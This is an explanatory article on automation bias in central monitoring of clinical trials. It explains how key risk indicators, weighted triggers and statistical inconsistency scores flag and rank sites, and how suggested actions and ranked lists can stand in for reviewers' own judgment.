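# Automation bias in clinical trial monitoring: how ranked lists and automatic signals can displace human judgment

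## What is central monitoring of clinical trials, and what is automation bias?

Central monitoring is the remote review of data from all the hospitals and clinics in a clinical trial while the trial is still running. It is meant to find problems at particular sites, such as missing data, breaches of the trial's rules or unreported side effects. Software often compares the sites first, flags the unusual ones and may rank them by risk. A person then decides what to do. Automation bias is the tendency to give automated output more weight than the evidence warrants. Research on it began in fields that had long used automated tools, especially aviation and healthcare. The bias matters in trials because the people who review the software's output are also the main safeguard against its mistakes.

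### Who does what in a trial

A large trial may run at a hundred sites in a dozen countries. The sponsor is the company or institution that starts the trial, manages it and arranges its funding. At each site an investigator, usually a doctor, leads the team that enrols and treats participants. Many sponsors hire contract research organisations (CROs) to do some or nearly all of the sponsor's work. Under the *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), the European Medicines Agency's edition of the international standard for trials, a sponsor may transfer any of its tasks but keeps ultimate responsibility for them, including for a contractor's decision to take no action at a site.

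The site monitor, called a clinical research associate in industry, visits individual sites or connects to them remotely to read medical records, confirm that participants gave consent before joining, and check how the site stores and dispenses the drug. This person is also the site's contact with the sponsor. The central monitor rarely sees a site and works from the data that all the sites send in. The medical monitor, usually a physician, handles medical questions, such as whether a run of abnormal liver tests at one hospital is a reason to worry. Separately, an independent group called the data monitoring committee reviews safety and results as they come in and recommends whether the trial should continue.

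These roles overlap in practice. For *Central data monitoring of clinical trials*, Hurt, Casbard and colleagues surveyed the UK's registered academic trials units in 2025, and 33 of 52 responded. At most units, a mix of statisticians, data managers and other staff shared ten of the sixteen central monitoring tasks in the survey. These tasks include looking for missing forms, values far outside the expected range, and treatment that started too late. Staff also compare sites on measures such as the proportion of patients with an adverse event, which is any medical problem that arises during the trial, whether or not the drug caused it. Only 18 of the 33 units ever checked for fabricated data. In an earlier survey of the same network, 19 of 36 units used no automated monitoring reports.

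This work aims to protect participants' rights, safety and well-being and to keep the results reliable, and the guideline gives both aims equal standing. The two aims often fail together. If a site does not record that a drug makes people faint, nobody protects the next participant there, and the drug reaches the market looking safer than it is.

### From checking everything to checking where the risk is

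The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued its first guidance on monitoring nearly forty years ago. For the next two decades, sponsors mostly followed it by sending site monitors on frequent visits to compare every entry in the trial's data forms with the original medical records, a practice known as 100% source data verification.

Verification is expensive and leads to few corrections. Duke-Margolis' *Improving the Implementation of Risk-Based Monitoring Approaches of Clinical Investigations* (2019), which summarises a workshop that a Duke University policy centre held with the FDA, cites one calculation that verification takes about a quarter of the budget of a phase 3 trial (the large, late trials that support approval). It also cites a study in which verification led to corrections in only 1.1% of the data. Verification catches copying errors, so a form that accurately copies a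 wrong or invented record will pass. Comparing the data with other sites' data has at least a chance of exposing such a record.

Regulators began to push for risk-based monitoring in 2013, when the FDA and the European Medicines Agency both published papers in favour of it. This approach concentrates effort where a problem is likely or would do most damage. The international standard adopted it in 2016, and the current revision, in force in the European Union since July 2025, goes further by letting sponsors use central monitoring to reduce site visits or, where it suits the trial, use it alone. Remote monitoring is not automatically risk-based, as the FDA pointed out at the 2019 workshop. A sponsor that checks everything remotely saves on travel but still doesn't focus its effort on the main risks.

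How widely companies have adopted central monitoring depends on what one counts as adoption. The best recent figures come from the January and February 2026 Impact Report of the Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development, a research group at Tufts University. According to Proch (2026), *The Latest On RBM Uptake?*, an interview with the Tufts researcher Beth Harper, 75% of large sponsors and 51% of small ones had partly or fully adopted central and risk-based monitoring. Much of this adoption was partial. ICON's *Where monitoring models are heading* (2026), a contractor's commentary on the same survey, puts 43% of respondents at the stage of pilots or partial implementation.

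Estimates of how many trials use risk-based methods vary widely. *Quantifying the Net Financial Value of Deploying Risk-Based Quality Management* (2026), an article by two Tufts researchers in the trade journal Applied Clinical Trials, cites their centre's 2023 finding that about 57% of trials used some risk-based component. The *RBQM Landscape Summary Report* (2025) from ACRO, the contractors' trade association, reports that 96% of trials in 2024 had at least one such component, up from 53% in 2019. But a trial needs only one component to count, and around nine in ten trials have an initial risk assessment, which qualifies. The figures for specific components are more useful here. Nearly half of the ongoing trials in ACRO's data used central monitoring, and nearly half used key risk indicators, which are chosen measures that flag a site when it passes a threshold. Among trials with more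 than 1,000 participants that started in 2024, 30% still had full source data verification, an older type of check.

Software-assisted central review is common but not universal, and many sponsors run it alongside older methods. When a sponsor acts on it, the effect on a site can be large. In *Clinical Research Associates (CRAs) And Risk-Based Monitoring (RBM)*, Harper, Do and Getz asked site monitors in 2025 about their work in 2024. On a traditional schedule, monitors visited a site about every seven weeks, for two eight-hour days. On a risk-based schedule, they visited high-risk sites every six weeks, medium-risk sites every eight and low-risk sites every twelve, and a visit to a low-risk site lasted one day of about seven hours. On those averages, monitors spend roughly a quarter as much time at a low-risk site as they would on a traditional schedule, though remote contact makes up some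 of the difference.

The Tufts researchers let respondents decide what earns a site that label, and Harper told Proch that every company has its own criteria. Some go by departures from the trial's rules, others by anomalies in the data, and some have "a sophisticated algorithm". The site monitors' reasons for unscheduled visits give a hint of what attracts attention. Data problems, such as late entry or a large number of queries, made up 31.5% of the reasons, enrolment or retention 29.9%, and participant safety 7.5%. The measures that most often prompt these visits are therefore largely about paperwork and pace. A medical monitor can pursue a safety question by telephone the same day, so the low figure for safety doesn't mean that sponsors neglect it.

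Central monitors, who read the output, also know less about a site than its site monitor does. Most site monitors in the survey (62.9%) found central monitoring reports at least somewhat helpful. They also complained that the reports arrived late, and they wanted central monitors to know the trial's protocol and the disease better and to discuss findings with them. For example, a central monitor may see missing data at one hospital rise from March onwards, while the site monitor knows that the coordinator there left that month.

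### Automation bias and its two errors

Most later work uses the definition of automation bias written by the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and colleagues: the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring). The person looks at the flag instead of the data. This produces two kinds of error, and both have easy counterparts in a trial.

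A person makes an omission error when they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. Suppose a busy clinic records only the side effects that patients mention unprompted. Its adverse event rate is low, but not low enough to cross the sponsor's threshold, so the dashboard shows the clinic in green. (A clinic that reported no adverse events would be easier to catch, and Harper gives this as an example of what these systems find.) The central monitor attends to the eleven red sites instead, the clinic's next visit is twelve weeks away because its risk level is low, and nobody ever asks how it collects side effects.

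In a commission error, by contrast, a person follows a wrong flag, rank or suggestion. Suppose a referral hospital treats patients who are sicker than the average participant, so they have more adverse events and miss more appointments. The hospital crosses two thresholds, and the system flags it and suggests retraining. The central monitor agrees without checking how ill the patients were when they joined, which would have explained the flag. The staff then spend an afternoon being retrained in work they already did properly. At worst, they conclude that the sponsor wants to hear about fewer adverse events. The conditions for this error are ordinary. *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts*, a paper on how sites select patients, describes sites that apply the same enrolment criteria differently and monitoring dashboards that include adverse event rates.

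Not every such error is evidence of bias. If the central monitor had no way of learning that the clinic was under-reporting, the system was not sensitive enough and the central monitor did nothing wrong. The case for bias is stronger when the central monitor could easily have found the evidence, say in a site monitor's visit report or a chart one click away, but did not look because the light was green. The two situations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

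Automation complacency is closely related to automation bias. It occurs when a person who trusts an automated system checks on it less than its reliability justifies. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that complacency appears when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. A central monitor with several trials, each with its own dashboard and queue of flags, works under much the same conditions. Complacency here would mean that the monitor gradually stops opening the charts for green sites, which causes no immediate problem but makes an omission error more likely later.

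*MDEF-AI*, a framework for evaluating AI advice in clinics, has a separate term, "AI omission trust", for treating a missing alert or a low-risk score as positive reassurance. A missing alert means only that no measure passed its threshold. In risk-based monitoring, a low-risk label also leads to fewer and shorter visits, and visits are one of the few ways to discover that the label was wrong.

### Reliance, over-reliance and rejection

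It is reasonable for central monitors to rely on software, because nobody can hold the data of a hundred sites in their head, and a monitor who ignored a well-tested ranking in favour of hunches would probably do worse. In 1997, as *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* recounts, Parasuraman and Victor Riley distinguished misuse of automation from disuse. Misuse is over-reliance, which leads to both errors above. Disuse is the failure to use automation that would have helped. Later work by John Lee and colleagues added that sound reliance depends on knowing what a system can and cannot do, so more trust is not in itself an improvement.

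Disuse is a risk in trials. *The Current Status and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence in Bladder Cancer* calls it algorithm aversion, in which people reject advice even when it is correct. "Alert fatigue" can also lead to disuse. A software company's representative at the Duke-Margolis workshop warned that so many notifications can crowd a dashboard that they distract from the errors that matter most. A central monitor who has closed thirty false alarms in a row may close the next one without reading it, even if it correctly flags a clinic that invented patients.

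Reliance on automated flags is sound if a person's trust in them follows the evidence, and biased otherwise. The person's acceptance rate is not enough to tell which it is. For example, two central monitors could have the same rate, each accepting 19 of 20 flags in a month, after working very differently. One checks the data behind every flag and finds 19 real problems and one false alarm. The other checks no data and rejects one flag because the site has a good reputation.

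*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about drug errors, explains that the software prevents errors when it is right, but if doctors leave the search for errors to it, it replaces their own checks instead of adding to them. The same risk is greater in trial monitoring because sponsors deliberately reduce site visits and source data verification, so more depends on how the central monitor uses the information on the screen.

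### What a signature shows

Good clinical practice leaves the final decision in this process to people. Qualified and trained staff carry out central monitoring, and when a report contains something that needs escalation, the sponsor has to decide on the action and record the decision. Participants in the 2019 workshop likewise agreed that a dashboard alert does not always call for action, but that someone always has to evaluate it and decide.

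The usual proof that someone did so is a name, a date and often a signature. In the guideline's glossary, a signature serves to "show expression of will" and to authenticate the person who signed. It shows that this person approved the retraining of the referral hospital, but not that they looked at the hospital's patients first or would have reached the same view without the suggestion on the screen. The central problem of human review in trial monitoring is that a person signs every decision, but the signature is no evidence that they used their own judgment. The clinic that under-reports side effects has no signed decision at all, because the system didn't flag it and so there was nothing for anyone to sign.

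## How does a monitoring system produce flags, scores and ranked lists of sites?

Monitoring software flags and ranks sites by three main methods, and one product may offer several. Key risk indicators each measure one aspect of a site's work, such as how late it enters data. Triggers are yes-or-no rules that add points to a site's score. Central statistical monitoring runs hundreds of tests on the trial's data and combines the results into one number per site. The arithmetic is simple, but people choose the settings at almost every step, and those settings can determine whether a site that under-reports side effects is marked green or red.

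### Key risk indicators

An indicator is usually a fraction. *Does Central Monitoring Lead to Higher Quality?* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2022) defines the adverse event rate as the number of non-serious adverse events at a site divided by the number of patient visits there. (Most of the authors work for CluePoints, a company that sells monitoring software.) Its indicator for late data entry is the average number of days between a patient's visit and the entry of the form, calculated over the site's 60 most recent forms. If a site improves in June, its data entry indicator will soon reflect the improvement, but its adverse event rate will take much longer to do so because it counts everything since the trial began.

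The software then compares the result with a threshold. A fixed threshold is a number the sponsor sets in advance, such as ten days for data entry, and does not depend on the other sites. A statistical threshold is a limit on how far a site's result can differ from the rest of the trial. In one cancer trial that de Viron and colleagues describe, a site had reported no adverse events in 16 visits. The system flagged it because, at the trial average of almost 0.8 events per visit, the site would have reported about 12.8.

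A free tool from the drug company Gilead shows the calculation in full. It covers twelve indicators, according to Wu, Childress and colleagues (2024) in *Good Statistical Monitoring*, and by default it gives each site a z-score on each one. A z-score measures how far the site lies from the trial's average, relative to the variation one would expect. For adverse events per day in the study, the formula is:

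z = (site's rate − trial's rate) ÷ √(φ × trial's rate ÷ site's patient-days)

The factor φ (phi) allows for sites that differ more than they would by chance. The tool estimates it as the average of the squared z-scores before adjustment, so φ is about 1 if chance explains all the variation.

Suppose participants across a trial have an average of 0.02 adverse events per day, and one clinic has recorded 26 events in 2,000 patient-days, where the average rate would give 40. If φ is 1, the clinic's z-score is −2.2. By default, the tool marks a site amber if its z-score is above 2 or below −2, and red if it is above 3 or below −3, so the clinic is amber. If the sites vary so much that φ is 2, the z-score shrinks to −1.6 and the clinic is green. An example configuration from OpenRBQM, an industry project that helps develop the tool, is stricter about low rates, with limits at −1 and −2. Under those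 limits, the clinic would be red in the first case and amber in the second.

This method can hide a problem in two ways. Because φ is calculated from all the sites, including faulty ones, a few extreme sites widen the limits for every site and may partly hide one another. The tool also does not flag sites with too little data, which by default means fewer than three patients or 30 patient-days, so a new site may have no flag because the tool has not yet assessed it.

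### Triggers and weighted scores

TEMPER, a study that University College London ran in three cancer trials, used triggers to choose sites for visits. Diaz-Montana, Cragg and colleagues (2019) explain in *Implementing monitoring triggers and matching of triggered and control sites* how its software turned most rules into a comparison of this form:

sample ÷ population > threshold (or <, where a low value is the worry)

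In one example, a trigger fires if more than 1% of a site's data fields are missing or under query. A site with 90 such fields out of 5,000 is at 1.8%, so the trigger fires and adds its weight, normally 1, to the site's score. The software adds up each site's points and sorts the sites by total. A site at 18% would get the same point from this trigger as the site at 1.8%, so the score doesn't show how far a site is over the threshold.

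In the TEMPER software, some triggers fired only if a site met the rule at two reviews in a row, so that a brief problem did not set them off. A trigger with a weight of 0 appeared on the report but did not affect the score. Seven of the 38 triggers were manual: a member of the trial team switched them on, for instance because of a general concern about a site. Once switched on, a manual trigger counted towards the score in the same way as an automatic one.

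The table below gives an invented example with five sites and four triggers: missing data, slow answers to queries, late forms, and fewer serious adverse events than expected. (Serious events are those that lead to death, a hospital stay or comparable harm.)

| Site | Triggers that fire | Score with all weights at 1 | Score with "few serious events" at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Missing data, slow answers, late forms | 3 | 3 |
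| B | Missing data, slow answers | 2 | 2 |
| C | Late forms, few serious events | 2 | 5 |
| D | Few serious events | 1 | 4 |
| E | None | 0 | 0 |

With equal weights, Site A ranks first, B and C tie for second, and D is near the bottom. Suppose a physician on the team argues that unreported harm is worse than late paperwork, and the team raises the weight of the trigger for unreported harm to 4. The order becomes C, D, A, B, E, although nothing at the sites has changed. If the budget covers two visits and the team follows the list, Site D gains a visit and Site A loses one.

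None of the TEMPER teams changed a weight during the study. Equal weights are still a judgment, because they treat a late form as being as serious as a missing report of a hospital admission. In the scheme that Gilead publishes for its own tool, a red flag for too few adverse events adds 32 points, and one for too many adds 2. Red flags for frequent queries, slow answers to queries, late data entry and frequent changes to data also add 2 each. A site with all four of these gets 8 points, a quarter of what it would get for having too few adverse events.

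A trigger's influence in practice can differ greatly from its weight. *Monitoring metrics over time* (Yorke-Edwards, Diaz-Montana and colleagues, 2022) tracked the TEMPER triggers over time. In one trial, two of the 17 triggers accounted for most of the points and seven never fired. In another, one trigger stayed on throughout the study at all 16 sites the team had picked for a visit and at ten of the 16 comparison sites. A trigger that fires nearly everywhere adds the same amount to nearly every total, so it has little effect on the ranking, even if its weight is high.

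### Central statistical monitoring

Indicators and triggers cover only the problems somebody expected, while central statistical monitoring tests almost everything in the database, whether or not anyone thinks it important. CluePoints staff describe their company's version in de Viron, Trotta and colleagues (2024), *Does Central Statistical Monitoring Improve Data Quality?* The software applies one to eight tests to each variable. For blood pressure, one test might compare the site's mean with the trial's, another might measure how much the readings vary between patients, and another might count missing values.

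Monitoring software can run tens of thousands of tests on a single trial. *Detection of Fraud in a Clinical Trial Using Unsupervised Statistical Monitoring* (de Viron, Trotta and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed a stroke-prevention trial from the early 1990s in which one site had committed fraud. The software ran 838 tests at each of 60 sites, more than 50,000 in all. Of the 838, 337 concerned missing data and reporting rates, 319 concerned categories such as yes-or-no answers, and 167 concerned continuous measurements. Two checked for visits on Saturdays and Sundays, which the trial did not allow.

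Sites differ for innocent reasons, so the software uses mixed-effects models, which separate the variation between sites from the variation between patients. Desmet, Venet and colleagues (2014) set out a simple case in *Linear mixed-effects models for central statistical monitoring of multicenter clinical trials*. Each patient's value is the trial's mean plus a deviation for the site and a deviation for the patient. The mean of an ordinary site with n patients should then vary around the trial's mean with this variance:

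variance between sites + (variance between patients ÷ n)

Suppose that systolic blood pressure averages 130 across a trial, with a standard deviation of 3 between sites and 15 between patients. One site has nine patients and a mean of 137. For a site of that size, the expected standard deviation of the mean is 5.8, and the p-value (the probability of a difference at least this large from ordinary variation alone) is 0.23. At a site with 100 patients, the expected standard deviation is 3.4, and the same mean has a p-value of 0.04. The system flags only the larger site. Trotta (2020) calls this a desirable property in *Harnessing CSM to Drive Risk-Based Quality Management*, a CluePoints paper, but concedes that small data problems at small sites may go unnoticed.

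### From 500 results to one score

Each site typically has at least 500 p-values, too many for anyone to read, so the software combines them into a weighted geometric mean by taking the weighted average of their logarithms and converting the result back. Very small p-values lower this mean more than they would an ordinary average.

The weights correct for overlap between tests. Systolic and diastolic pressure tend to rise together, so one faulty blood pressure cuff could count twice. Suppose four tests give 0.001 for systolic pressure, 0.001 for diastolic pressure, and 0.5 for each of two unrelated variables. With equal weights, the geometric mean is 0.022. Giving each blood pressure test half weight raises the mean to 0.063, which makes the site look less unusual.

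This mean is not itself a p-value. At a site with nothing wrong, p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the geometric mean of a large number of them should be near 0.37. If 500 tests were independent, a mean of 0.34 would already be among the lowest 5% expected at such a site. Real tests overlap, which makes the mean vary more, so no standard table shows how unusual a given mean is. The software instead uses resampling, which recalculates a statistic on many random redraws of data to find how often chance produces a value as extreme as the real one. This gives the site an overall p-value.

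The data inconsistency score is that p-value on a logarithmic scale:

data inconsistency score = −log₁₀(p)

The software flags sites that score at least 1.3, which corresponds to p = 0.05 because the base-10 logarithm of 0.05 is about −1.3. A p-value of 0.01 gives a score of 2, and each further point means a p-value ten times smaller. The software then ranks the sites from the highest score to the lowest.

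In the stroke trial, five of the 60 sites scored above 1.3. The fraudulent site ranked second, with a score of 4.14. The site that ranked first, with a score of 5.0, had enrolled older patients with more illnesses. The score measures how unusual a site's data are, which can reflect differences in its patients as well as fraud.

### How many flags chance produces

Even when nothing is wrong, about 5% of results fall below a threshold of 0.05. A trial with 75 sites and 500 tests at each yields 37,500 p-values. If no site has a real problem and the p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 1,875 of them fall below 0.05, an average of 25 per site. Overlap between tests does not change that average, but it makes the chance results cluster, so some sites will have many more than 25. The total can also be lower than 1,875 if the system uses Fisher's exact test, which Gilead's tool offers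 as an option for percentages. That test is conservative in small samples, where fewer than 5% of results tend to fall below the threshold.

Key risk indicators produce fewer chance flags because there are fewer indicators. Twelve indicators at 75 sites give 900 results. If the z-scores follow the normal curve, about 41 will lie beyond ±2, including two or three beyond ±3. The stricter limit of −1 for low adverse event rates alone would flag about 12 of 75 ordinary sites.

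A sponsor that opened a risk signal for each of the 1,875 results would have far more signals than its staff could investigate. Trotta describes one remedy, which is to adjust the individual p-values for the number of tests. Another is to require two kinds of evidence. *Quantifying Eligibility Pattern Shifts* gives such a rule, under which the software flags a site only if there is a high probability, such as 80%, that its risk score exceeds the threshold and its rate of failed screenings is also high.

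The data inconsistency score replaces hundreds of results with one, but some sites will still be flagged by chance. Of 75 ordinary sites, about four would score at least 1.3. De Viron and colleagues (2024) explain that the software does not adjust for this because its designers would rather flag too many sites for inspection than too few.

The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides 0.05 by the number of sites. In the stroke trial, with 60 sites, this raises the cut-off from 1.3 to about 3.1 and removes three of the five flags. All three belonged to sites with no known fraud, so the correction seems to help on the final data, but it would have delayed the flag at the fraudulent site. When de Viron and colleagues reran the analysis on the data as they stood at earlier dates, that site already scored 1.73 in May 1991, enough for a flag without the correction. In February 1992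 it scored 2.88, still below 3.1, so the corrected rule would have flagged it at least nine months later.

### The choices behind the output

A score of 2.88 depends on settings that people choose, even though it looks objective and anyone who repeats the calculation with the same data and settings should get much the same result.

The people who set up a monitoring system first choose which variables it tracks. Each TEMPER trial team picked its own triggers, mostly by refining criteria it already used, and nobody had tested beforehand whether those criteria predicted problems. Klatte (2023) describes a University Hospital Basel dashboard whose contents follow from a risk assessment of the particular trial, so the dashboard may not include a chart for a risk that the assessment overlooks.

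Central statistical monitoring tests everything, so the design of the trial's data forms determines how much each topic counts. In the stroke trial, 141 tests concerned medical history and 42 concerned adverse events. The score adjusts for overlap between tests but not for clinical importance, so a topic with many questions on the forms can affect a site's rank more than a topic with few.

Thresholds can also be adjusted. Trotta says that analysts can choose the detection method and tune the threshold to the type and size of the trial. The TEMPER teams changed three thresholds partway through, and such a change can alter a site's score even if the site's work stays the same. Users of eClinical Solutions' software can also copy settings from another study, according to the help page *Configure RBQM in Data Central Configuration* (RBQM stands for risk-based quality management). Copying saves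 work, but thresholds that suited a trial of a skin cream may be wrong for a trial in advanced cancer.

The least visible choice is the comparison group, which is usually all the sites in the trial. De Viron and colleagues (2024) report that the software created 19 risk signals for one site in a digestive disease trial. The study team closed 15 of them at once. The site's patients were unusually ill, and some assessments did not apply under its country's version of the protocol. Comparing the site with others in the same country might have prevented some of those signals, though a country with three sites offers little to compare with.

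Outsiders can seldom check how a monitoring system produces its flags, scores and rankings. In *Central statistical monitoring in clinical trial management*, a review of 24 papers, Fronc, Jakubczyk and colleagues (2025) note that little information is available on which methods sponsors use, and that sponsors do not routinely report the results.

### What comparison between sites cannot see

If every site in a trial records only the side effects that patients mention unprompted, the trial's average is low, each site is close to it, and the whole dashboard is green. The same happens if all sites misread a protocol instruction in the same way or use devices with the same calibration error.

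The fault does not even have to affect every site. Desmet and colleagues found that the method fails once about 20.65% of the data share the same large shift. The reason is that the software estimates the trial's mean and spread from all the data, including the faulty part. Suppose that a proportion w of equally large sites reads too high by some very large amount d. These sites pull the trial's mean up by wd, which leaves them only (1 − w)d above it. They also stretch the standard deviation to about d√(w(1 − w)). A flag at p < 0.05 requires a distance of 1.96 standard deviations, so the software flags the faulty sites only if

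(1 − w) > 1.96 × √(w(1 − w))

The software can detect a fault only when the share of sites that have it, w, is below 0.2065. It can barely detect a fault that affects one site in five, and it cannot detect one that affects one site in four. A larger error doesn't help, because it increases the spread across sites in proportion. For this reason, de Viron and colleagues (2021) advise against using the method in trials with fewer than five sites.

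Fixed thresholds can reveal a problem that affects every site. If 5% of the data are missing at every site, every site breaks a 1% limit. All the sites receive the same point, so the ranking doesn't separate them, but the central monitor can see that something is wrong everywhere. Sponsors can also set limits for the trial as a whole, known as quality tolerance limits. *Risk-Based Quality Management*, a paper that argues for central monitoring, suggests limits on the percentage of patients lost to follow-up and the percentage with errors in the trial's main outcome. To set any such limit, the sponsor needs to know roughly what figure would be normal, but for side effects of a new drug, the trial may be meant to find that out.

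### What current software does with the result

On the CluePoints platform, a result beyond the threshold automatically creates a risk signal, which the study team must review and eventually close. The company's product page, *Key Risk Indicators (KRIs)*, also describes a list that ranks sites by their performance problems and compares each site with the other sites and with the user's own thresholds. The two comparisons can give different results. For example, a site that enters data after 12 days exceeds a 10-day limit but looks normal if the other sites take just as long.

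The software from eClinical Solutions automates a little less. Its help page *Use RBQM Dashboards in Data Central* describes alerts for breached thresholds, but also menus where users create risk signals themselves. A study report lists the sites from high risk to low. Indicators without data appear in grey and are left out of the score. This avoids penalising a site for a measure that does not apply to it, but a site that has not submitted the relevant data also avoids a bad score on that indicator.

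This software can also recommend an action in an indicator's details panel, if someone has configured one. The recommendation is part of the indicator's settings, so it may not reflect a site's circumstances. If the sponsor has entered "retrain site staff" for high adverse event rates, the referral hospital with very ill patients could get the same advice as a site that has misunderstood the reporting rules.

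None of these released functions requires a language model. A language model could add a written summary of a site's flags or suggest an action suited to that site. An agent (a model that carries out several steps by itself) could open the risk signal, search the visit reports and draft a message to the site. A vendor may announce such functions well before any trial uses them. These functions would also select among the results, which the formulas above do not do. If a site has 25 results below 0.05 and the summary mentions four, the model has left out 21, and a central monitor who reads only the summary will not know what they were.

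## How does the system's output become the decision?

A person formally decides what to do about each site, but the software's output has often determined much of that decision already. By then, the software has generated some risk signals and not others, ranked the sites and perhaps suggested an action.

### One signal from creation to closure

Suppose the clinic from the earlier example, with 26 adverse events where the trial's average would give 40, has two research nurses. One asks every patient about a list of symptoms, and the other writes down only what patients mention unprompted. The first nurse's patients account for 23 of the 26 events. The clinic's z-score of −2.2 is just past the limit of −2, so the system creates a risk signal.

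At −1.9 there would have been no signal, although the second nurse would still be missing side effects. The threshold determines what there is to review, and teams may change it for reasons unrelated to a particular site. Stenning, Cragg and colleagues (2018) report in *Triggered or routine site monitoring visits for randomised controlled trials* that one trial team in TEMPER, the study of triggered visits, required a higher return rate for data forms ahead of an interim analysis (an early look at a trial's results).

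The clinic's signal joins 40 others on a list, where its single amber flag places it 31st. The central monitor has one afternoon, starts at the top and gets as far as number 18. The clinic therefore goes unreviewed that afternoon, although nobody has decided that it can wait.

Suppose the monitor reaches a site further down the list the next day and thinks it deserves a visit. The budget covers only two visits that month, which go to the two sites at the top. The limit on visits has turned the ranking into a cut-off, so even a tiny difference in score between second and third place decides which site gets a visit. A site whose own risk hasn't changed can also drop below the cut-off because another site got worse or the budget shrank.

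The monitor opens the signal and finds a suggested action, "retrain site staff on adverse event reporting". Retraining is sensible, but it affects only the reporting of future events. To recover the missing ones, someone has to go through the medical records of the second nurse's patients. The monitor can accept the suggestion with one click, while choosing a different action takes a telephone call, a written justification and perhaps an argument about the budget. The suggestion therefore becomes the default, even if no procedure makes it one.

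A written summary can make checking the data seem unnecessary. In this case it might give the adverse event rate as 0.013 per patient-day against an average of 0.020 and describe the other indicators as normal. That summary would be accurate, but it would omit that nearly all the events come from one nurse's patients, which explains the flag. A monitor who opened the patient list might notice this in a few minutes.

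The monitor then has to record a reason. If the form already contains the system's text, the file will read "Low adverse event rate. Site staff retrained." An auditor will find a named person, a decision and a reason, but the entry would be the same if the monitor had checked nothing. An entry such as "Second nurse does not use the symptom list; check records of her 14 patients" is better evidence of a review, because someone had to investigate to write it.

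On the CluePoints platform, as de Viron and colleagues describe it, a signal stays open until the study team considers it resolved or no longer applicable, for example because the site has closed. Teams close every signal by the end of the study, so a log with every signal closed doesn't show that anyone solved the problems.

The number that triggered a signal may also move back toward normal without any follow-up, because extreme results tend to be less extreme the next time (regression to the mean). De Viron and colleagues checked this in two older trials that had no central monitoring. Of the sites that the software would have flagged, 56% had a less unusual overall score by the end. Where teams did follow up, the figure was 83%. The comparison was not randomised, but it suggests that follow-up helps. Because more than half of the scores improved without central monitoring, a better score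 is weak evidence that anyone fixed the problem at a particular site.

### Four stages of automation

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) provides a standard way to describe how much of this path a machine has taken over. It divides a task into acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and acting on it. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. For selecting a decision, the computer offers no help at the lowest level. At successively higher levels, it suggests one option, carries that option out if the person approves, or carries it out unless the person objects in time. At the highest level, it acts without consulting anyone.

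The common features of monitoring software fit on this scale roughly as follows.

| Feature | Stage it automates | What the central monitor still has to do | How judgment can drop out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard | Acquiring and analysing information | Decide which results matter and why | The monitor opens only the red and amber sites |
| Ranked list | Analysing information; selecting a decision too, if the team simply visits the top sites | Decide whether the order suits the purpose | The team never discusses the sites below the cut-off |
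| Suggested action | Selecting a decision | Find the cause and consider other actions | The monitor accepts the suggestion without looking for a cause |
| Automatic action | Acting | Notice a wrong action and reverse it | Nobody reviews what the system has done |

A ranked list is designed only to analyse information, but the way a sponsor uses it can turn the ranking into the decision. If a sponsor has two visits to allocate and always gives them to the top two sites, the ranking determines which sites are visited, however the procedure manual describes it. The same software remains an analysis tool at another sponsor, where the team debates which of the top 15 sites to visit.

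A system that creates a risk signal by itself is already acting automatically. A wrong signal does little harm, because someone can close it. An automatic reminder about late forms is also fairly harmless. Automatically cancelling a visit when a site's score falls would be much riskier, because the visit might have shown that the score was wrong.

Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how operators work with automation, agree with a fellow researcher, Kaber, that models like this scale may not describe how people behave in complex systems, and that their predictions can differ from what happens in practice. That warning seems fair here, because the four stages describe what the software does, and a central monitor who receives only a dashboard may still follow its colours without thinking. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) makes the related argument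 that scores and thresholds in schools, hospitals and workplaces help define what a decision is about before anyone makes it, and can shift attention and responsibility even when a person formally decides. The argument is philosophical and does not measure how often this happens.

### Why rank sites at all

Giving central monitors the flags in no particular order would probably be worse than ranking them, even though a ranked list can take over a decision this easily. An unranked list still has an order, perhaps by site number or date, and a monitor who runs out of time will miss whatever comes last. It is easier to defend missing a site because of its low score than because of its high site number.

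Reviewers also receive more alerts than they can read. Joshi (2025), in *Data Monitoring for Large Scale Public Health Data*, describes this problem at Delphi, a Carnegie Mellon University research group that publishes public health data and receives about 15 million new data points a week. The group first tried established methods for detecting outbreaks and outliers, but these produced more alerts than the staff could inspect, many of them false. Joshi then built a better detector, but across millions of data series it gave thousands of points the same maximum score, so reviewers still could not tell where to start. Another method broke the ties by ranking each point in its context, which let reviewers find notable outliers 9.1 times faster than before.

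The figure measures speed in a case outside clinical trials, and it doesn't show how many important points sat too far down the list for anyone to read. Still, clinical trials have the same problem on a smaller scale. Diaz-Montana and colleagues report that TEMPER's automatic triggers fired 4,525 times over 23 meetings. That is an average of almost 200 per meeting, too many for any team to discuss one by one, and a team picked about two sites at each meeting.

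Ranking can also help staff notice what they would miss. The TEMPER list sometimes brought up sites that the teams might otherwise have overlooked. Staff notice a major protocol breach at once, but they may miss a high rate of data queries at a quiet hospital. A team without a list would also have made omission errors, with no record of the sites it never considered.

### How the FDA uses ranks

The FDA has tested CluePoints software under a research agreement with the company. The agency inspects only a small share of the sites in the trials that companies submit for approval. *A Data Anomaly Detection Tool for Site Selection at FDA*, by agency statisticians Wang, Schuette and Kam, explains that the software ranks sites by data inconsistency score and that in practice only larger sites with the highest ranks are recommended for inspection.

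A small site is therefore less likely to be inspected, both because it is less likely to score high and because its size may rule it out even if it does. This is defensible for the FDA, because the trial is usually over or nearly so by the time the agency has the data, and a site with five patients can seldom change the result. The rule would be harder to defend if a sponsor used it during a trial, because those five patients may still be taking the drug.

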